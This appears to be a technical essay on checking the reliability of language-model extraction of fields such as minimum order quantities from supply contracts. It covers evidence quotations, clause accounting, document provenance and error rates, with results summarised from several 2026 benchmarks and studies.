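A model may generate a value from memory, or fill in a typical one, and then attach a passage that happens to contain it. A schema that puts the value before the evidence can encourage this, because the model writes the fields in order and must select a quotation for a value it has already written. Putting the evidence first is an easy improvement, but it does not guarantee that the quotation determined the value.

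*NumLeak* (2026) describes how a model asked for a particular date's figure can return one it memorised in training. The study tested this on a standard stock-market dataset and then on economic and climate series. When an investment strategy is tested on past data, such recall makes the model appear to predict results it only remembers.

Nandula's experiment with retries gives some evidence that models fit quotations to values. When an answer failed a check, the software reported which check had failed and let the model answer once more. Across the ten models, the retries added 204 correct answers, but also 79 wrong ones that passed every check. Of the answers that passed on the second attempt, 28% were wrong, compared with 15% of those that passed on the first. The retried questions were probably harder, which would account for part of the difference. But Nandula points out that a model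 can also keep its wrong value and pass by quoting another line where that value appears. Retries would be safer if the model weren't shown its earlier answer.

A minimum order quantity (MOQ) of 150 is correct if the current contract sets it, even if the model guessed the number. How the model reached the value matters more when the documents contain several candidates. A model that has already written 100, a common minimum, may quote the old master agreement, which set the MOQ at 100, instead of the addendum that raised it to 150. The support check should therefore also search for passages that contradict the value.

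Whether a model read a value or remembered it also matters when a company predicts the model's accuracy on new documents. A model may do well on public filings partly because it has memorised them, which won't help it with a private contract. Nandula reduced this risk by using recent filings, 89 of the 90 from 2026. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another benchmark based on company filings, forbids outside knowledge and grades an answer as incorrect if any number in it lacks a clear source in the supplied text. This rule penalises remembered figures that are missing from the text, even if they are true, but it can't detect those that also appear there.

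A developer can test whether a model is answering from memory by changing a number in a copy of the document. If the contract's minimum is changed from 150 to 170 and the model still returns 150, the value did not come from the text. The test shows how often a model ignores the document, but not whether it did so for a particular value in live use.

### Clauses that no field mentions

If the model overlooks the addendum's monthly shipment cap, every value it returns can still have perfect evidence. A system can catch the omission only by starting from the document and accounting for each clause.

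Wu and colleagues built such a check into their program for repairing optimisation models. It works as follows:

1. Code splits the problem description into numbered clauses.
2. A language model lists the requirements in the description and assigns every clause either to one or more requirements or to background. It does not receive the optimisation model under review, so it cannot copy that model's omissions.
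3. Code confirms that each requirement's quotation is in the description and marks important clauses that remain unassigned.
4. A language model compares the finished list with the optimisation model and reports requirements that are missing or wrong.

For a contract, let $C$ be the set of clauses, $E_f$ the clauses that field $f$ uses as evidence, and $B$ the clauses marked as background. The clauses left over are

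$$C \setminus \Bigl(B \cup \bigcup_f E_f\Bigr).$$

If no field quotes the shipment cap and nobody has marked it as background, it goes into this set for a person to review. A clause that has no place in the schema, such as an exemption from penalties during a strike, goes into this set too, and the reviewer can then decide whether the schema needs another field.

Wu and colleagues tested their program on 801 optimisation models written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, 442 of which gave the wrong result. The program's checks flagged 416 of the 442 (94.1%) as wrong or uncertain and passed the other 26. They also flagged about 78 of the 359 models that gave the right result. Nearly all of these flags were false alarms, since a manual review found real errors in only four of the 359. One of the four left out a requirement for at least five large boxes, but its result was still right because the best plan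 used six.

About 84% of the flags were correct, but only because more than half of the optimisation models were wrong. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, 1,000 cases with 50 errors would produce 47 correct flags and about 206 false ones. A company with an accurate extractor might therefore reserve this kind of check for contracts where an omission would be expensive.

The study does not show how much of the benefit came from assigning clauses, because Wu and colleagues removed that step only together with the other checks against the source. When they instead asked a language model to look for errors directly, the share of wrong results flagged fell from 94.1% to 87.1%. The share the program corrected fell more, from 36.9% to 12.4%, probably because errors are easier to fix with a precise account of what is missing.

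Checking that every clause is accounted for can also miss part of a clause. The addendum sets a lead time of six weeks, or ten for orders placed from August to October. If a field quotes this sentence as evidence for six weeks, the clause counts as used, even if no field records the ten weeks. Code can also list every number in the contract and require either a field or a reason for leaving it out. This is especially useful for long lists, where omissions seem more common. Tan and D'Souza's models found 45% of the complete records in papers with up to five results, but 32% in papers with more than 30.

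A model can also mark an important clause as background, which removes it from the set without warning. Reviewers should also check a sample of the clauses marked as background. Accounting for clauses doesn't cover an addendum that the search never found.

### False and outdated sources

All of these remedies compare a value with a document, so they cannot catch an error in the document itself. If a supplier's summary sheet gives the MOQ as 1,500 because someone typed an extra zero, even a perfect extractor will return 1,500 and quote the sheet accurately.

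Some sources don't have a single right reading. Wu and colleagues reviewed 339 of the failed optimisation models by hand and could not judge nine of them, because the problem description contradicted itself or left an important choice open. One description requires aircraft to land no earlier than their target times but also sets a penalty for landing early. An extractor could quote a sentence to support either reading. The schema should therefore allow "ambiguous" as an answer, with a quotation for each reading.

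The reliability of the documents also limits how much confidence any value deserves. Let $p$ be the probability that an extracted value matches its document, and $a$ the probability that a value matching its document is still true. The value is then both correctly read and true with probability

$$a\,p \le a.$$

If 1% of the addenda in an archive give an MOQ that no longer applies, then $a = 0.99$. Even a perfect extractor would then fall short of the 99.2% confidence that the two-supplier example required when the risk was a missed minimum of 150, so the archive itself would have to improve.

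People sometimes write false statements on purpose. A fraudulent invoice may clearly show a bank account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The account number passes the location check and the support check, and its confidence score is high because the print is easy to read. The extraction is correct, but the company loses money because it trusted the invoice.

The defence has to come from *provenance*, the record of where a document came from, and from *authority*, which determines what kind of document may set a field. A company could use rules such as these:

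| Field | What may set it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| MOQ | Signed contract or addendum | Minimum billed on recent orders |
| Supplier's bank account | Verified supplier record | Call to a number already on file |
| Quantity delivered | Warehouse receipt | Supplier's invoice |

Under these rules, an invoice can prompt the company to check a new bank account but cannot change the account by itself. The evidence record needs to include the sender, the date of receipt and the type of document so the gate can apply the rules automatically. Code should take these details from the company's own systems, because a false document can also misstate them.

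Authority rules delay genuine changes, and they treat a forged addendum as binding if it gets into the contract archive. Checking a second source can catch the forgery, but only if that source is independent. If someone copied one document from the other, their agreement adds no evidence.

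## How often do unsupported values still get through?

A company could quote several error rates for the same system. Suppose the system extracts ten fields from each of 100 supply contracts, for a total of 1,000 fields, and the contracts state values for only 900 of them. The system returns 880 of those values correctly, leaves the other 20 blank, and invents values for 20 of the 100 fields that should be empty. Invented values make up 2.2% of the 900 values it returned, but it filled 20% of the fields it should have left empty.

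If another batch of contracts leaves out half the values and the system behaves the same way, it returns 489 correct values and 100 invented ones.

| Measure | 100 fields absent | 500 fields absent |
|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 20 | 100 |
| Share of returned values that are invented | 2.2% | 17.0% |
| Share of absent fields that the system fills | 20% | 20% |
| Invented values per contract | 0.2 | 1.0 |

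A buyer deciding whether to trust a minimum order quantity (MOQ) needs the share of returned values that are invented. The share of absent fields filled is better for comparing models, because it doesn't change with the mix of contracts. The rate per document matters for planning reviews, and it can be high even when the rate per value is low. If 0.9% of values are unsupported and the errors are independent, a record with 26 filled fields has at least one of them with probability

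$$1 - 0.991^{26} \approx 21\%.$$

Barrow and colleagues' best checker caught 86% of unsupported values, and Lin and colleagues measured the share of quotations that reproduced the answer. Neither figure is an error rate in any of these senses.

### Errors before any gate

In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, the pass rate depends heavily on which fields are counted. Six models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families each processed 35 PDF documents, and 4.6% of all fields passed. Excluding company filings with a 369-field schema, for which no model produced a usable record, raises the pass rate to 28.0%. Among records that fitted the schema, 72.9% of fields passed.

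A record that doesn't parse can delay an order, but it can't give the optimiser a false number. The 72.9% figure is therefore the closest of the three to what a gate would handle, although it comes mostly from the easier documents. The remaining 27.1% combines omissions, misread fields and hallucinated fields. The benchmark's scoring rules distinguish these errors, but its published results don't give a separate rate for each.

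Credit agreements, the documents most like a supply contract, average 137 pages and have a 13-field schema. The four GPT and Gemini models got 439 of 520 fields right (84%). Both Claude models scored zero because Anthropic's interface limited PDFs to 100 pages, so their scores don't measure how well they extract fields.

With the providers' structured output modes, the number of usable records fell from 107 to 77 out of 210, largely because all three providers rejected the schema for résumés. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements also fell, from 86.9% to 70.0%, but GPT-5.2's pass rate on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

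*RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) scored values and evidence separately on 20 documents from US states that regulate PFAS, a large group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Each model returned a value and a supporting passage for every field. The evidence score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of that passage match those of the passage human annotators chose.

| Model | Value score | Evidence score |
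|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Granite 4.0 micro | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The smallest model's values were only somewhat worse than GPT-4o's, but its evidence was far worse. A gate that required good evidence would withhold many of that model's correct values. A company planning to use a gate should therefore choose a model for the quality of both its values and its evidence.

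A model can lose points on these evidence scores by quoting a valid passage that the annotators didn't choose, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean that 36% of the values lack support. The scores also exclude documents for which a model's output was unusable (three of the 20 for GPT-4o).

A model can also extract the right value but cite the wrong passage, or the reverse. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.95 for naming the state that issued a document but 0.68 for the supporting passage. For the document's reference number, it scored 0.40 for the value and 0.62 for the passage. Some documents have both a bill number and an act number, and the prompt did not specify which to return.

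The six models rarely invented whole regulations. At least 89% of the regulations each model returned matched a real one, and for three models all of them did. The models omitted regulations more often, missing between 14% and 29% of them.

### Removing made-up legal citations

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the clearest tests of a filter on real documents. DeepSeek V3 divided Italian tax-court judgments into legal issues and listed the citations relevant to each. Software then removed citations it could not match to the judgment, and two tax law experts examined the results for 50 judgments.

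The software tries up to three tests for each citation of a law, a court decision or official guidance:

1. Search the judgment for the citation's text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. Convert the citation and all those in the judgment to standard legal identifiers, and look for a match.
3. Search for the citation's number, with its year no more than 100 characters away.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number. The software keeps a principle only if it appears in the judgment and on a list of 182 that the experts drew up.

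| Citations | Total | Unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal principles, before the filter | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| All other citations, before the filter | 235 | 11 | 4.7% |
| Everything, before the filter | 264 | 31 | 11.7% |
| Everything, after the filter | 228 | 2 | 0.9% |

The filter removed 29 of the 31 unsupported citations, but also seven of the 233 valid ones. In both of the unsupported citations that got through, the number and year matched figures in the judgment, but the court was wrong.

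Much of this success came from the list of principles. Twelve of the 31 unsupported citations were phrases that appear in the judgment but are not legal principles. A location check alone would probably have kept those 12 as well as the two that got through, leaving 14 unsupported citations among about 240, or 6% instead of 0.9%.

After filtering, the experts still considered about 27% of the citations irrelevant to the issue they were attached to. They also judged 19% of the model's explanations of why the court cited a source to be wrong. The filter did not test relevance or explanations, so the 0.9% measures only whether the citations are genuine.

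Piccioli and colleagues drew the 50 judgments at random from the 328,605 that the system processed. Two unsupported citations in 50 judgments would mean about 13,000 in the whole collection. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be close to zero or more than 30,000.

### Rechecking facts against a contract

In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a support check while keeping everything else the same. In their system, a language model extracts facts from a document, and a solver applies fixed rules to them. One of their tests used ContractNLI, a public dataset for judging whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

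The model reads each contract twice, and the system answers only if both readings lead to the same result. A language model then compares each fact behind the answer with the contract, and the system withholds the answer if any fact fails this recheck. Li and colleagues applied the recheck to readings they had already recorded, so it accounts for the whole difference between each model's two rows.

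| Model and check | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, agreement only | 1,533 | 252 | 306 | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek, agreement and recheck | 1,482 | 189 | 420 | 11.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite, agreement only | 858 | 128 | 51 | 13.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite, agreement and recheck | 844 | 120 | 73 | 12.4% |

For DeepSeek, the recheck withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers (25%) and 51 correct ones. For Seed, it withheld 8 of the 128 wrong answers (6%) and 14 correct ones. The percentages are a fairer comparison than the counts because the two models answered different numbers of questions. The recheck helped both models, but most of the wrong answers that had passed the agreement test also passed the recheck. Li and colleagues note that the rechecking model can misread the source in the same way as the first model.

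For DeepSeek, the recheck removed 63 wrong answers and withheld 114 answers in total, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than $114/63 = 1.81$ times as much as a withheld one. For Seed, the ratio is $22/8 = 2.75$. In the two-supplier example, an invented minimum cost 180 and a review cost 6, a ratio of 30, so even Seed's weaker recheck would be worthwhile, before counting the cost of the extra computing.

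The system also attaches a certificate to an answer that the contract supports or contradicts the statement, but not to an answer of "neither", which depends on the absence of evidence. After the recheck, certified answers were no more likely to be right than uncertified ones. DeepSeek got 12.0% of its certified answers wrong, compared with 10.3% of its uncertified ones. For Seed, the figures were 12.8% and 12.0%.

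### Errors that every reading repeats

Requiring two readings to agree removes random slips but keeps mistakes the model makes every time. Li and colleagues prove a limit on what repeated readings can achieve. Let $\beta$ be the share of questions on which the model tends to repeat the same mistake. On those questions, each reading gives the same wrong answer with probability at least $1-\sigma$, where $\sigma < 1/2$. On all other questions, each reading is right with probability at least $1/2 + \gamma$, where $\gamma > 0$. The readings are otherwise independent.

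If the system takes $k$ readings and answers only when more than half agree, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly satisfies

$$\beta\left(1 - e^{-2k(1/2-\sigma)^2}\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}(k) \;\le\; \beta + e^{-2k\gamma^2}.$$

Suppose the model tends to repeat a mistake on 10% of questions, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$. With two readings, the formula gives an error rate between 4.7% and 62.7%, which is too wide a range to be useful. With 20 readings, the range is 10.0% to 10.2%. More readings bring the error rate closer to 10% but cannot bring it to zero.

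How much this matters depends on the model. Li and colleagues tested five models on 240 constructed, multi-step legal questions, and the system answered only when two readings agreed.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | 233 | 0 | 0% |
| K2.6 | 227 | 1 | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 225 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 224 | 27 | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 220 | 36 | 16.4% |

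Acceptance rates are all between 92% and 97%, so a company that tracked only how often the two readings agree would hardly notice the difference between the best model and the worst. To see it, the company would have to compare a sample of accepted answers with the correct ones. Even K3's perfect result is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.3%, at 95% confidence.

K3 did slightly worse in an earlier version of the test, with nine wrong answers out of 235. In that version, it could write any kind of fact and sometimes wrote the conclusion as a fact from the source. In the later version, K3 was instructed to write only basic facts, and the solver worked out the conclusions. This change also affected which facts K3 proposed, so the restriction may not explain the whole improvement. A contract schema can follow the same rule by including a field for the MOQ but not one for "order permitted",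 which code can work out.

### Accuracy and acceptance with medical calculators

Li and colleagues' medical test closely resembles the procurement system. A language model extracts a patient's details from a clinical note, and ordinary code feeds them into one of 55 medical calculators. The code gives the right result whenever its inputs are right, so every wrong result comes from an extraction error.

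The basic version withholds a result if its extractions of the inputs disagree. A stricter version also requires two results to match. In a third version, the same model answers the withheld cases directly, with the calculator's formula in the prompt but no check on its answer.

| Model and version | Acceptance rate | Accuracy among accepted | Correct among all 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, basic | 88.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
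| Seed, two matching results | 78.0% | 92.9% | 72.5% |
| Seed, withheld cases answered without a check | 100% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek, basic | 82.9% | 90.4% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek, two matching results | 66.6% | 95.2% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek, withheld cases answered without a check | 100% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Requiring two matching results cut DeepSeek's wrong results from 88 to 35, but also cut its correct results from 824 to 698. The remaining 35 had passed every check, so about one accepted result in 20 was still wrong. In ExtractConf's highest-scoring band, about one field in 110 was wrong, but that band contained only 40% of the fields. These are separate operating points, not full error curves. BatteryLake promises an error curve but doesn't include one.

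The strict version withholds the harder cases. When the models answered those cases without a check, each got about one in five wrong. Using these answers fills in every case, but it brings the overall error rate back to about 10%, close to that of the basic version. A system that has to fill every field should therefore label unchecked values, so that the optimiser can treat them differently.

### Several controls added at once

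Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect from checking evidence in *REPORT-OPS*. They tested their system, which writes reports about the operation of a supercomputing centre, on 68 requests with three models (GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3). Valid evidence supported 40.58% of the claims in the reports without an evidence gate and 90.06% with the full system.

Besides checking for a quotation, the full system specifies which evidence each kind of claim needs, which sources have the authority to provide it and which dates it must cover. It also looks for contradictions and can qualify or withhold a conclusion. The rise of almost 50 percentage points is the combined effect of all these controls.

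In another of their comparisons, adding a verification step to an ordinary search-and-answer system raised the share of supported claims only from 23.55% to 25.61%. This suggests that checking an answer afterward does little if the system has not collected the right evidence.

Konate and colleagues also measured how often the system gave an unqualified answer when it should have qualified or withheld it. With the gate, the rate fell only from 82.05% to 76.92%, or to about 10 of the 13 requests of this kind. The share of reports that two judging models rated good enough did not rise either (70.42% without the gate and 68.63% with it).

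The same researchers wrote the system's evidence rules and the reference answers, using records from a single centre. The 90.06% may partly reflect how well the rules match those answers, and another organisation's rules might fit its documents less well. The test covered claims in reports rather than extracted fields, so the result is not an error rate for a procurement system.

### Evidence that is present and evidence that is verified

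Some papers describe systems that supply evidence with the values they extract from real documents, but don't report how often that evidence is genuine. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) describes one such system for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The bank accepts a security as collateral only if it meets certain criteria, and the details needed to check them are in prospectuses that can run to hundreds of pages. A language model extracts each value with an exact quotation. The model and ordinary code then decide whether the security meets six criteria.

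The study does not describe any software step that searches the prospectus for the quotation. Its results come from comparing values and decisions with human annotations on a test set, rather than from daily use at the bank. The results also depend partly on people, because the system can use human annotations of an issuer's standard terms.

When the system judged a prospectus eligible, it was right 90% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B and 91% with Command-R. Accepting every prospectus would have been right about 71% of the time, because 203 of the 285 annotated documents were eligible. With that split, the reported figures imply that the system accepted 20–22% of the ineligible prospectuses. But the reported accuracy doesn't fit that split and implies a rate of 13–15%. Either rate is a better measure of the bank's risk than the 9–10% of acceptances that were wrong.

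A wrong value can also go unnoticed when the decision is correct. Hamotskyi and colleagues point out that the decision only requires the principal amount to be fixed. If the model extracts a different fixed amount from the prospectus, the decision is still right.

Mortezaagha (2026) reports on a system that extracted data from 734 biomedical articles about measuring levels of certain blood thinners. The system recorded a supporting sentence for nearly all of the decisions it counted as supported. This figure measures whether the evidence field was filled in. The sentence in that field could still be miscopied or describe a different group of patients.

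In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the passage in Slovak criminal verdicts that describes what the offender did. Only 26 of 100 extracted passages matched the source exactly, but 97 were at least 95% similar. Software found where each passage came from and stored the court's text instead of the model's.

The passages averaged about 1,257 characters. If copying errors were spread evenly, a 26% chance of a perfect copy would mean about one error every 930 characters. A 35-character MOQ clause would then fail an exact search about 4% of the time, so short quotations would need far fewer repairs.

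Storing the court's text guarantees that a passage is genuine, but the model can still choose the wrong one. Bendová and colleagues tested this separately on 400 verdicts, and in 91.75% of them the model's passage closely matched the one law students had chosen. The Bundesbank and biomedical figures don't include a rate for the choice of passage.

### What newer models may change

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The most recent well-known models they tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and several studies used much older or smaller models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, published guessing rates for newer models in late 2026, but those rates are for facts recalled from memory and may not predict how often a model guesses when it has a contract to read.

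Some of the measured failures have probably become less common. Many of the unusable records in *ExtractBench* had a stray comma or ended too early, and software or a better model can often fix such errors. Copying also seems to have improved, since Ma and colleagues found few discrepancies with GPT-5.4.

Newer models may not make fewer errors that pass a check. In an additional run of Li and colleagues' medical test, GPT-5.2 had an acceptance rate of 72.0%, and 8.8% of its accepted results were wrong. Seed and DeepSeek had lower error rates under the same two-result rule. A company therefore can't assume that a check will work equally well after it changes models.

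A better model also produces fewer unsupported values, so false alarms make up more of what the gate withholds. If only 2% of values were unsupported, a filter as accurate as the one for Italian citations would withhold about 29 valid values for every 19 unsupported ones. Reviewers might then start approving withheld values without reading the evidence.
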